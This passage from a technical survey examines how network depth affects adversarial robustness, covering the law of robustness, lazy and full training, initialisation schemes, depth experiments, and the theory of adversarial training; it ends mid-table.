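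The next step uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which states that sums and functions of one variable are enough to write any continuous function of several variables exactly:

$$f(x) = \sum_i g_i\Big(\sum_j h_{ij}(x_j)\Big)$$

The functions h act like a first hidden layer and the functions g like a second, so the construction needs three weight layers. Each function on the list needs its own g and h. Bubeck and Sellke fit every g and h into one activation function by placing them on separate stretches of the number line, and large offsets move each neuron's input to the correct stretch. They then put the networks for all 2^(2^d) functions side by side. The output weights depend on one free number, a. For example, setting a to 7 turns on function 7 and turns off the rest.

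In 30 dimensions, this network can handle about 10.7 million points with one free parameter. Ignoring constants, the law with p = 1 would require a K of about 18,000, but the construction needs only about 160. The proof of the law breaks down because a can be as large as 2^(2^d). A grid over that range has so many values that log q is of the order of 2^d, which is larger than n.

The example uses a very unusual activation function. Bubeck and Sellke don't know how to describe it explicitly and guarantee only that it is continuous, whereas the two-layer conjecture and the depth-D law both assume a Lipschitz activation. The example shows that a law for all continuous activations must limit the parameters once there are three layers, but not that an ordinary deep network can break the law.

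This trick doesn't work for a network stored on a computer. If each weight is a 32-bit number, the number N of possible versions of an architecture with p parameters is at most 2^(32p), so log N is at most about 22p at any depth. Bubeck and Sellke also prove their theorem for finite sets of functions, without assumptions about weights or activations. For stored networks, it gives a bound of √(nd/(22p)), ignoring constants. Depth and large weights together can therefore lower the bound by a factor of at most about 4.7 compared with √(nd/p). The single parameter in the 30-dimensional example needs one bit for every cell, or about 134 megabytes, instead of 32 bits.

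### Two layers with weights of any size

The general law left the original conjecture unproved, because the conjecture allows two-layer networks to have weights of any size. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved it up to a logarithm for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation:

$$K \ge c\sqrt{\frac{n}{m \log(Cmnd)}}$$

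Here c and C are constants that depend on the activation. For 500 neurons and 50,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers each, the logarithm is about 25, so the bound falls from 10 to 2.

A finite grid can't cover weights of unlimited size, so Shmalo covers the functions that the networks compute instead. Enormous weights can produce a very smooth function. Two otherwise identical neurons with output weights of a million and minus a million, for example, cancel exactly. The proof first merges such neurons, leaving a linear function plus a sum of terms

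$$\alpha_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_j \cdot x - t_j)$$

in which every uⱼ has length 1. Each term puts a kink in the function along a hyperplane, the flat surface where uⱼ·x = tⱼ. After merging, no two terms have the same hyperplane.

Kinks on different hyperplanes can't cancel. Two different hyperplanes either never meet or meet in a set of lower dimension, as two walls meet in a line, so every hyperplane has a point that lies on none of the others. Crossing the hyperplane at that point in the direction uⱼ changes the slope by exactly αⱼ. Since every slope of the function lies between −K and K, |αⱼ| is at most 2K. (On a sphere the bound has a correction factor, and the argument requires at least three dimensions.) The merged weights are now bounded, so the counting argument works again.

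Moving the kinks close together doesn't help. The function 10,000·ReLU(x) − 10,000·ReLU(x − 0.0001) is 0 for negative x and 1 for x above 0.0001, but its slope in between is 10,000.

With a second hidden layer, a neuron can switch along a bent surface, and two such surfaces can coincide in one region and separate in another. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

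When x₂ is negative, both terms equal ReLU(x₁), and their kinks along x₁ = 0 cancel. When x₂ is positive, the kinks lie on different lines. The size of either weight can't be inferred from the slope at a point on the shared part, so the two-layer argument doesn't carry over directly.

Shmalo calls two layers "the critical depth" because the law holds for two-layer networks with unlimited weights but fails for three-layer ones. But the two results concern different activations. Bubeck and Sellke asked for a counterexample with ReLU, and nobody seems to have published one, so it remains open whether a three-layer ReLU network with unlimited weights can break the law.

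Smooth activations are still a problem even with two layers. For a smooth φ, the function

$$\frac{\varphi(u \cdot x + \eta) - \varphi(u \cdot x)}{\eta}$$

can stay smooth as η shrinks, although its output weights are 1/η and −1/η. With η = 0.001 they are already 1,000 and −1,000, so a small K no longer bounds the weights. Shmalo has partial results for general activations, including a proof for networks with one hidden neuron when there are enough data points for the dimension.

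Shmalo also trained ReLU networks to fit 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured smooth solutions:

| Hidden neurons | Steepest slope found | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 96 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 384 | 4.8 | 0.7 |

Making the network 16 times wider hardly made it smoother. There may be better solutions that the optimiser did not find, but the result shows that the law poorly predicts how much smoother a larger network will be in practice.

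### Other data and discrete outputs

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a bound of √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region, which includes real images as well as random points on a sphere. The proof still requires polynomially bounded parameters. The factor d disappears because a function with Lipschitz constant K may vary by about K over such data, instead of K/√d. Wu and colleagues describe this as confirming the two-layer conjecture for such parameters. But their bound uses the number of parameters instead of the number of neurons, so for a two-layer network it is smaller than the conjectured bound by a factor of √d.

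They also proved a bound of n^(1/d), for n points in d dimensions, that holds for any model, regardless of its depth, weights or number of parameters. If a bounded region contains enough points, some must be close together, and noisy labels will often differ between neighbours. The bound matters only when n is very large compared with d. For 60,000 points, it is about 3 when d is 10 and almost exactly 1 when d is 3,072.

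The table compares these bounds for 50,000 inputs of 3,072 numbers each and 1.54 million parameters (500 hidden neurons in a two-layer network). The figures leave out constants, and only the Shmalo figure includes the logarithm.

| Result | Depth | Weights | Lower bound on K | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (conjecture) | 2 | Any | √(n/m) | 10 |
| Shmalo, piecewise-linear activations | 2 | Any | √(n/(m log(Cmnd))) | 2 |
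| Bubeck and Sellke | D | Polynomial | √(nd/(Dp)) | 7 for D = 2; 1.4 for D = 50 |
| Wu and colleagues, any bounded data | Any fixed | Polynomial | √(n/p) | 0.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, any bounded data and model | Any | Any | n^(1/d) | 1.004 |

K isn't a useful measure for a classifier that outputs only a class, because its output jumps at every decision boundary. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary instead, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. For a finite set of classifiers and isoperimetric inputs, they prove that any classifier that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most about

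$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\right\}$$

where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With about one parameter per training point, the distance is at most of the order of 1/√d, the same scale as in random networks. A distance that doesn't shrink as d grows requires about nd parameters.

Depth enters this bound only through the number of classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues point out that the bound also covers quantised and spiking networks, since the proof doesn't need a continuous output. It is therefore one of the few results here that apply directly to multi-layer spiking networks. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance and test accuracy both grew with network width.

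### From smooth fits to robust test results

The law concerns how well a network fits its training data, while users care about new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, begin with a simple inequality. Suppose a network has squared training loss R, and an attacker can move each input by at most ε. The output then moves by at most Kε, so the training loss under attack is at most (√R + Kε)². No network can have an expected test loss below the label noise σ², with or without an attack. The difference between test and training loss under attack is therefore at least

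$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + K\varepsilon\big)^2$$

If σ² = 0.25, R = 0.09, K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the training loss under attack is at most 0.16 and the test loss is at least 0.25. So a network that memorises noise smoothly can look more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive two lower bounds on K. The bound for all smooth functions together is again of order n^(1/d). The bound for only those functions with a small loss under attack also depends on the size of the perturbation. Neither bound contains the number of parameters or layers, so this work doesn't settle whether depth helps.

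### Smooth functions that need a third layer

The law concerns labels that are at least partly random, and depth can matter much more when the labels follow a pattern. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, construct functions on the unit ball whose Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the input dimension d. A three-layer network of polynomial size can approximate these functions as closely as desired, but a two-layer network can't get its error below 0.05 unless its width or its weights are exponentially large in d.

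Earlier separations were less relevant to robustness because they needed either a function that becomes steeper as the input dimension d grows or an extremely small error. For functions of constant smoothness, some ruled out only errors below about 1/d⁵, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels.

Safran and colleagues start from a problem known to be hard for two-layer circuits: deciding whether two lists of bits both have a 1 in an odd or even number of positions. They embed this problem in a smooth function. They then show that randomising each input in ways that preserve the answer would turn any small two-layer network that is right on most inputs into one that is right on all of them. Such a network would contradict the known result about circuits.

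The inputs in this proof cluster around exponentially many separate points. This clustering is probably essential, because Hsu and colleagues had earlier shown that two-layer networks of polynomial width can approximate every function of this smoothness when the inputs are uniform and the error is fixed. The separation concerns what a network can represent, and does not guarantee that training would find the three-layer solution. Safran and colleagues call it a major open problem to prove a separation this strong when the data lie in a bounded region and the two-layer weights can be any size.

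## How does depth affect robustness after ordinary training?

Ordinary training fits a network only to unaltered examples. Several theorems show that two-layer networks trained this way have adversarial examples, and parts of the proofs carry over to deeper networks. None of them shows whether extra layers make a trained network more or less robust, and experiments that vary depth have given conflicting results.

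### Lazy training keeps the weakness of random weights

In lazy training the weights barely move, so a trained network may inherit the adversarial examples of its random starting point. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* proves that this happens in networks with one hidden layer. The network has m hidden ReLU neurons, Gaussian starting weights of variance 1 and output weights fixed at ±1/√m, and its inputs are d-dimensional vectors of norm 1. Training may move each hidden weight vector by at most C₀/√m, where C₀ is a constant. At any given input, one gradient step on the input with a length of order 1/√d flips the sign of the output, with high probability over the starting weights. The result covers every network within that range at once, regardless of how the weights were chosen, so even adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further.

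The proof takes the one-step argument for random networks and limits what training can change:

1. The output stays of order one. Each hidden neuron's value changes by at most C₀/√m and has an output weight of size 1/√m, so all m neurons together change the output by at most C₀.
2. The gradient stays long. Training can change it substantially only by switching neurons on or off, and a neuron can switch only if its weighted sum started within C₀/√m of zero. With 100,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, that is about 2.5% of them.
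3. The gradient stays nearly constant close to the input, because the weight changes and the perturbation together still switch few neurons.

The count in the second step assumes one hidden layer. The hidden neurons receive the image itself, which training doesn't alter, so only a change in a neuron's own weights can switch it. In a deeper network, training also changes the values that later neurons receive. The paper leaves multi-layer networks to future work.

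The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24), ignoring constants, where d is the number of input values. No width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, so the experiments matter more for realistic sizes. The experiments trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in MNIST images of 25 to 784 pixels, with test error below 1%. The perturbation needed to flip a prediction, relative to the length of the image vector, shrank roughly as 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. This relative perturbation was larger when the weights could move further from their starting values, which suggests that less lazy training gives more robust networks, at least against a one-step attack.

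Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare lazy and full training in a case that they can solve exactly. The network learns a quadratic function xᵀBx + b₀ from unlimited Gaussian data, and they measure sensitivity by the average squared length of the gradient. If a network with m quadratic hidden neurons trains fully, it learns the m largest eigenvalues λ of B. Its sensitivity, as a share of the target function's own, is then

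$$S = \frac{\lambda_1^2 + \cdots + \lambda_m^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \cdots + \lambda_d^2}$$

and its relative test error is 1 − S. A network with a 20% error has 80% of the target's sensitivity. Greater accuracy therefore costs robustness, but the network never becomes more sensitive than the function it is learning. A lazily trained network can, because its output is the initial random function plus a correction, and the random function's slopes may remain. The exact solution depends on there being one hidden layer. With a second layer of quadratic neurons, the network would compute a polynomial of degree four, and the eigenvalues of B would no longer describe it.

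### How full training can choose a fragile solution

Full training has a weakness of its own. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks whose training points are nearly perpendicular to one another. With logistic loss and unlimited training time, gradient descent in very small steps favours solutions with a large margin relative to the size of the weights. At such a solution, leaving out offsets, the weight vector of hidden neuron j is

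$$w_j = v_j \sum_i \lambda_i \, y_i \, \varphi'_{ij} \, x_i$$

Here vⱼ is the neuron's output weight, yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1) of training point xᵢ, and λᵢ is a non-negative coefficient. The factor φ′ᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active on xᵢ and 0 otherwise.

Each weight vector is thus a weighted sum of training inputs, which gives the attacker a single direction that works on all the neurons:

$$u = \sum_i y_i x_i$$

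Moving an input in the direction opposite to u lowers the weighted sum for every neuron with a positive output weight and raises it for every neuron with a negative output weight. Both changes push the output down.

Suppose there are 100 perpendicular training points of length √d, half in each class, with equal coefficients. Let u be the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones. Each hidden neuron responds to all the points of one class, so moving a positive point by −u/100 brings the output to zero. Since u has length 10√d, this move is a tenth as long as the input, while any two training points are about 1.4√d apart. A fit with one hidden neuron per point, like the smooth one that Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj constructed, withstands perturbations of a constant fraction of √d. However, training doesn't produce such a fit.

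Few real datasets consist of nearly perpendicular points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) applies a similar weight formula to clustered data, where many points surround a smaller number of nearly perpendicular centres. The trained network classifies new points well but is still fragile, even though robust networks exist. In the example above, the number of clusters would replace the number of points. With only ten tight clusters, the perturbation would be about a third of the input's length, which is large, so the effect is serious only when there are many clusters.

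If training a deeper network ends at the same kind of solution, the chain rule still makes each first-layer weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. But the slope of the output with respect to neuron j replaces the fixed number vⱼ. This slope depends on the later layers and can be positive for one input and negative for another. Moving against u then raises the output through some neurons and lowers it through others, so the proof fails, although deeper networks could still be fragile for the same reason.

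### Directions that the training data never use

Images vary mostly in a small number of directions. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) calculate that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions account for 95% of its variance. Their theorems assume that the data lie exactly in a lower-dimensional linear subspace, leaving ℓ directions in which the data do not vary.

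Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs. It therefore never changes the part of that vector that points outside the subspace, which keeps its random starting value. The network has learned nothing about these directions but still responds to them. If k of the m hidden neurons are active at an input, the gradient outside the subspace has a length of at least

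$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with high probability. For 2,856 unused directions out of 3,072 and half of the neurons active, this is about 0.48. Inputs of this size typically have a length of about 55, so a gradient of 0.48 can change an output of ordinary size within a short distance.

A long gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation outside the subspace flips the sign of the output, and that the same direction works for many inputs. This second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), so with 2,856 unused directions it covers at most eight hidden neurons. Its bound on the perturbation's size is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and contribute against the current sign, the bound is about 47 for an output of 1, which is close to the length of the image vector.

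Although the paper proves its results for two layers, the gradient result extends to deeper networks with little change. The unused part of the first layer never affects the network's output on the training data, so it has no influence on how the later layers train. Let g(x) be the slope of the output with respect to the weighted sums in the first hidden layer. At any input in the subspace, g(x) is independent of the random weights outside it. With starting weights of variance 1/d, the gradient outside the subspace therefore has a length of about

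$$\|g(x)\| \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{d}}$$

at any depth. In the two-layer setting the output weights are fixed, so ‖g(x)‖ is simply √(k/m). In a deeper network it depends on everything the later layers have learned and could be larger or smaller. The cause of the weakness is therefore present at every depth, but its size relative to the margin is unknown.

Starting with smaller weights addresses this cause, as does penalizing large weights during training, which gradually shrinks the unused part. Melamed and colleagues prove that both remedies help in their two-layer setting, and their experiments suggest that the same may be true of deeper networks.

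### Does the effect of depth depend on the starting weights?

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Robustness in deep learning* that, in lazily trained ReLU networks, depth helps robustness with LeCun initialisation but hurts it with He or neural tangent kernel (NTK) initialisation. LeCun initialisation gives each starting weight a variance of 1/N, where N is the number of values entering the layer. He initialisation doubles this to 2/N, which keeps the average size of the signal roughly constant across ReLU layers. NTK initialisation matches He in the middle layers but uses different variances in the first and last.

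Their measure is the average change in the output, to first order, when the input moves to a random point within a distance ε. For a network with L weight layers, m neurons per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs, they bound this change, divided by ε, by a constant times

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}\right)\gamma^{\,L-2}$$

where γ is 1/√2 for LeCun weights and 1 for He weights. This γ is the typical layer gain from mean-field theory. The term √(o/d) comes from the starting network, and the term before it allows for the changes that lazy training makes.

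Ignoring constants, the bounds for an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs are:

| Weight layers | He, width 1,000 | LeCun, width 1,000 | He, width 10,000 | LeCun, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

In the wider networks, depth barely changes the bound with He initialization and lowers it with LeCun initialization. In the narrower networks, the bound is higher at ten layers than at two, even with LeCun initialization. Most of the harm from depth in these figures comes from the allowance for training, which may be much too large.

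Two earlier papers had reached more pessimistic conclusions. Zhu and colleagues convert their results to the same measure, for NTK weights:

| Source | Bound | Growth from 2 to 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) | 2^((3L−5)/2) √m | 4,096-fold |
| *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) | √(mL), for very wide layers | 2.2-fold |
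| Zhu and colleagues | √(L³m/o) e^(−m/L³) + 1 | Almost none for very wide layers |

These results are consistent because all three are upper bounds. The newest implies that most of the growth in the older bounds came from how they were proved.

The more serious problem is that the measure depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without offsets by √2 turns LeCun weights into He weights. The output and its gradient both grow 32-fold, so the network becomes 32 times less robust by this measure, but its decision boundaries stay the same, as they do whenever the output is rescaled. The apparent advantage of LeCun weights at initialisation therefore has nothing to do with adversarial examples.

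Training could make the difference real by fixing the output to the scale of the labels, but a deep network within the LeCun bound can't reach that scale. In a ReLU network without offsets, the output equals the gradient times the input, so for an input of length 1 the output can't be longer than the gradient. With 20 very wide layers and ten outputs, the bound limits the gradient's length to about 0.006, ignoring constants, so the network can't reproduce labels of length 1. To fit its data, it would have to become much steeper than the bound allows, and the predicted benefit would disappear. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that deep networks with LeCun weights are hard to train.

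One of their lemmas also suggests that the real difference is output scale. If a fixed multiplier on the output makes up for smaller starting weights, and the learning rate is adjusted to match, the two networks compute the same function throughout training.

Their experiments nevertheless show the predicted trends. They trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 weight layers and 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer on MNIST. Average sensitivity rose with depth with He initialisation and fell with LeCun initialisation. It was also higher in ResNet-34 than in the shallower ResNet-18. They averaged sensitivity over random directions and did not measure margins or the distance to an adversarial example.

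The proof uses existing bounds on how much small weight changes can alter a deep network's gradient, including changes that reach a neuron through earlier layers. These bounds are useful for proving a deeper version of the lazy-training theorem, but a complete proof would also have to show that the output stays small and that the gradient stays nearly constant around the input. Outside lazy training, the theory of Zhu and colleagues covers sensitivity only in two-layer networks early in training. They explain that in deeper networks the weight changes in different layers depend on one another, so they are hard to bound separately.

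### Experiments that vary depth

Deeper networks were more robust in an early experiment. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with one, two and three hidden layers of 50 channels each. They measured the smallest l2 perturbation that changed each network's answer, as a fraction of the image's l2 norm. This distance increased clearly from one hidden layer to two, but only slightly from two to three. Changing the number of channels in the network with one hidden layer had almost no effect. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have 16 and 19 weight layers, both had an average distance of 0.003.

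Fawzi and colleagues expected depth to help because a more flexible classifier can use more robust features. They illustrate this with four-pixel images of a vertical or a horizontal line, where the vertical class is also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes only by brightness, so a faint brightness change, of length 0.1, fools it. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction, and fooling it takes a perturbation of length 0.71. In their tests on real images, flexibility helped less consistently. Moving from a linear to a quadratic classifier raised the average perturbation needed to fool the classifier from 0.08 to 0.19 on the digits 4 and 5, but lowered it from 0.04 to 0.03 on photographs of aeroplanes and cars.

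To compare the three convolutional networks fairly, they stopped training early where necessary so that each had an error rate of about 35%. This rules out accuracy as an explanation, but a network that learns faster stops training sooner. Khromov and Singh found that slopes grow during training, so some of the advantage of depth may come from shorter training. Each added layer also brought a pooling step, which shrinks the image inside the network.

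A decade later, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, found opposite trends on two datasets. One was MNIST and the other was a network intrusion dataset, in which a classifier uses 78 measurements of network traffic to detect malicious connections. They trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers and attacked them with FGSM. The results at a budget of 0.1, with weight counts worked out from the stated layer sizes, were:

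| Hidden layers | Weights in the intrusion detector | Its accuracy | Malicious traffic detected | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,056 | 93.9% | 70.0% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13,312 | 90.6% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 29,696 | 85.7% | 28.5% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 144,384 | 86.5% | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 152,512 | 80.0% | 0% | 45.1% |

Under attack, the deepest detector missed all the malicious traffic, but its accuracy was still 80% because most of the traffic was harmless. All five detectors were 99.9% accurate without an attack, so clean accuracy doesn't explain the difference in their performance under attack.

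On MNIST, whether depth helped depended on the perturbation budget. At 0.1 the deeper networks did better, but at 0.04 the network with one hidden layer scored 76.4% and the one with five scored 73.4%. Clean accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 90.7%, which is low for MNIST and suggests that the networks were poorly trained. FGSM may also have missed adversarial examples that a multi-step attack would find.

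elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the contrast to the number of inputs. They argue that 784 pixels make even a shallow network vulnerable, whereas 78 measurements leave a shallow detector with some natural protection that extra layers remove. Network size is another possible explanation. Between one and five hidden layers, the number of weights grew 30-fold in the detectors but only about fourfold in the MNIST networks, where the large first layer dominates the count. The experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

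Their follow-up, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), tested about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors that varied in depth, number of input measurements (12 to 123), activation function and dropout (randomly disabling neurons during training). The average attack success rate rose with depth under FGSM and two multi-step attacks, one of them PGD, so the earlier result was not limited to one-step attacks. However, the layer sizes followed the same pattern as before, and the data came from a corrected version of the same dataset, so this isn't independent evidence about depth in general.

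None of these experiments changed depth alone:

| Experiment | Width | Number of parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fixed at 50 channels | Not fixed | Matched at about 65% |
| Zhu and colleagues, MNIST | Fixed within each comparison | Grew with depth | Not matched |
| elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), intrusion detection | Varied | Grew 30-fold | Equal at 99.9% |
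| elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), MNIST | Varied | Grew about fourfold | 87.4% to 90.7% |
| elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), intrusion detection | Varied | Grew with depth | Nearly equal, above 99.5% |

The 2026 results also depend on how well the attacks worked. Detectors with ReLU neurons were much harder to fool than those with smoother activations, and elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to gradient masking. A ReLU neuron with a negative input passes back a gradient of zero, which gives the attack no information. If they are right, some of the ReLU detectors' apparent robustness comes from the weakness of the attacks, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might narrow the gap. It might also change the ranking by depth, since all three attacks in the study use gradients.

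## Does adversarial training work as well in deep networks as in shallow ones?

Adversarial training works in many deep networks, and the most robust image classifiers have dozens of layers. Theorems show that a two-layer network can learn a robust function from a reasonable number of examples, but the main convergence theorem for deeper networks covers only the training loss and applies only to extremely wide networks. Deep, narrow networks may not train at all without skip connections. In experiments that hold the number of parameters fixed, extra depth has helped some networks slightly and seriously harmed others.

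### Robust learning with two layers

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, consider a label y that depends on only k directions of a d-dimensional input:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = g(u_1 \cdot x, \dots, u_k \cdot x)$$

For example, the label might depend on two weighted sums of an image's 3,072 values. The learner knows neither the directions u nor the function g. It must achieve a small squared error when an attacker can move each input by up to ε in l2 distance.

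They first prove that the best robust predictor needs only the k relevant directions, provided that the label and the relevant part of the input are independent of the rest. Any predictor can be averaged over the irrelevant part of the input, and an attacker can then change its output only by moving the input along the relevant directions. The same attack would give the original predictor at least as large a squared error on average, because variation in its output due to irrelevant values adds to the error. This argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it holds for networks of any depth.

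The training procedure does depend on having two layers:

1. Train the first layer on unaltered examples, until enough of its weight vectors point along the relevant directions.
2. Freeze these weights and give the hidden neurons random offsets.
3. Train only the output weights, using adversarial training on new examples.

The third step is a convex problem because the output is linear in the weights that still change. The number of examples and neurons it needs doesn't depend on the input dimension d, so robustness adds no requirement that grows with d. The first step needs about d examples if there is one relevant direction and g is a polynomial, or about d² for some functions of several directions. For general functions, though, the third step's requirements grow exponentially with k. The theorem also assumes that this step finds the best output weights exactly, but in practice PGD only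 approximates the worst perturbation.

Ordinary training can provide the first layer here because it only has to find the right directions, and the output weights are then trained to use them robustly. This is compatible with the proof by Vardi and colleagues that ordinary training can favour fragile two-layer networks.

With more hidden layers, freezing everything except the output weights would still make the last step convex. But the output weights would then act on complicated functions of the input. The theorem measures the quality of the first layer by the angles between its weight vectors and the directions u, and one can infer little from these angles about what later layers compute.

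In practice, adversarial training usually changes every layer, and this theorem doesn't cover that case even for two-layer networks. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues tested it in networks with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. For all three target functions they tried, adversarially training both layers from random weights gave a higher error under attack than starting from a first layer that had already had ordinary training. Each training step used hundreds of fresh examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers don't yet know what the first layer learns when all layers are trained adversarially.

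The result is also specific to l2 attacks. An l2 attacker can change any u·x by at most ε, since each u has length 1. An l∞ attacker can change it by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values in u. For 3,072 inputs, this limit ranges from ε, if u depends on a single pixel value, to about 55ε, if u weights them all equally. Under l∞ attacks, the most useful directions for ordinary prediction may therefore be poor for robust prediction.

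### A convergence proof for deep networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) that adversarial training can succeed at any depth if the network is wide enough. Their network has H trainable ReLU layers of m neurons each, between a first and a last layer whose random weights stay fixed. If training moves a trainable layer's weights more than R/√m from their starting values, the algorithm pulls them back to that distance.

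The loss under attack is hard to analyse because it can jump when a tiny change in the weights makes the attack produce a completely different perturbation. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the attacker as an opponent who chooses a new loss function at every step. For any fixed choice of perturbed inputs, the network's output is almost linear in the weights near their starting values, so the loss is almost convex. Gradient descent therefore does nearly as well against this opponent as the best fixed set of weights.

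With high probability, training reaches a loss within κ of the best robust loss in the allowed range if the width is at least of the order of

$$\frac{R^9 H^{16}}{\kappa^7}$$

and also at least of the order of d². This is polynomial in the depth, but the power is so high that the theorem doesn't apply to any real network. With R = 1 and κ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, two trainable layers need about 7 × 10¹¹ neurons each, and ten layers need about 10²³.

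The theorem compares training with the best network in the allowed range, so the guarantee is useful only if that network is robust. Gao and colleagues show that a robust network exists by using two-layer networks, which deeper networks contain as a special case. In general, their argument requires quantities that grow exponentially with the input dimension. Lazily trained networks are fragile when their weights move by at most a fixed constant, but the argument avoids this problem because R, the limit on that movement, can be as large as the data require.

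The theorem's most serious omission is test performance. It bounds the loss on training examples, under the same attack used in training. Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones, and Gao and colleagues observe that extra capacity helps much less with the new images. The theorem also cannot show any benefit of depth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis makes no use of the network's structure beyond its width, so more layers can only worsen the bound.

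Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on capacity, measured by VC dimension. This is the largest number of points to which a family of networks can assign every possible combination of labels. A family that can robustly fit any n well-separated points in d dimensions needs a VC dimension of at least order nd, whereas n log n is enough for an ordinary fit. They take this as evidence that robust networks must be wider.

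But depth also adds capacity. By a known result, a ReLU network with P parameters and H layers has a VC dimension of at most the order of HP log P. Ignoring constants, a robust fit to 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each would then need at least 5 million parameters with two layers, but only about 250,000 with fifty. These are minimums, and they don't show that training could find a robust fit at either size.

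### Why deep, narrow networks need skip connections

According to mean-field theory, which describes networks at the start of training, a network is trainable only if each layer multiplies the squared gradient by a factor χ close to 1. Kumano and colleagues show that adversarial training lowers this factor.

They train on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the largest output change that an attacker can cause. Larger weights allow larger changes, so the penalty shrinks the weights. In a plain ReLU network that starts at the balance point, χ = 1, their theory gives

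$$\chi(t) = 1 - \frac{ct}{N}$$

where N is the width, t is the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate), and c grows with the attack budget.

A small decrease in χ matters much more in a deep network because its effect on the gradient compounds across layers. Suppose training fails once the squared gradient shrinks to 0.0001 of its original size on its way back through the network, a threshold Kumano and colleagues use in one comparison. χ can then fall by 60% before training fails in a network with 10 layers, by 37% with 20 layers, and by 17% with 50. Doubling the width halves the speed of the decline, which doubles the time before training fails.

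Careful initialisation can't prevent this. It sets χ to 1 at the start, which is enough for ordinary training of very deep networks, but adversarial training then moves χ away from 1.

Skip connections solve the problem. With weight variance σ²/N and ReLU activations, the factor changes from σ²/2 to

$$\chi = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Shrinking the weights now brings χ closer to 1 but never below it. Even if a block's weights were all zero, the gradient would still pass unchanged through the skip connection.

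Experiments on MNIST support the theory. With an l∞ budget of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain network with 20 layers of 256 neurons could not fit its training data under adversarial training, but one with 512 neurons per layer could. Ordinary training succeeded at all the widths and depths tested. The theory predicts the direction of these effects but not the exact boundary between networks that train and those that fail.

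### Capacity falls faster in deeper networks

Kumano and colleagues also calculate how adversarial training changes a network's capacity. They use the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how strongly the output responds to proportional changes in the weights. For a plain network with L trainable layers, this capacity is of the order of

$$L - \frac{tL^2}{N}$$

The first term is the initial capacity, which grows with depth. The second is the loss during training, which grows with the square of depth. At a width of 1,000, leaving out constants, the formula gives:

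| Training time t | Depth 10 | Depth 50 |
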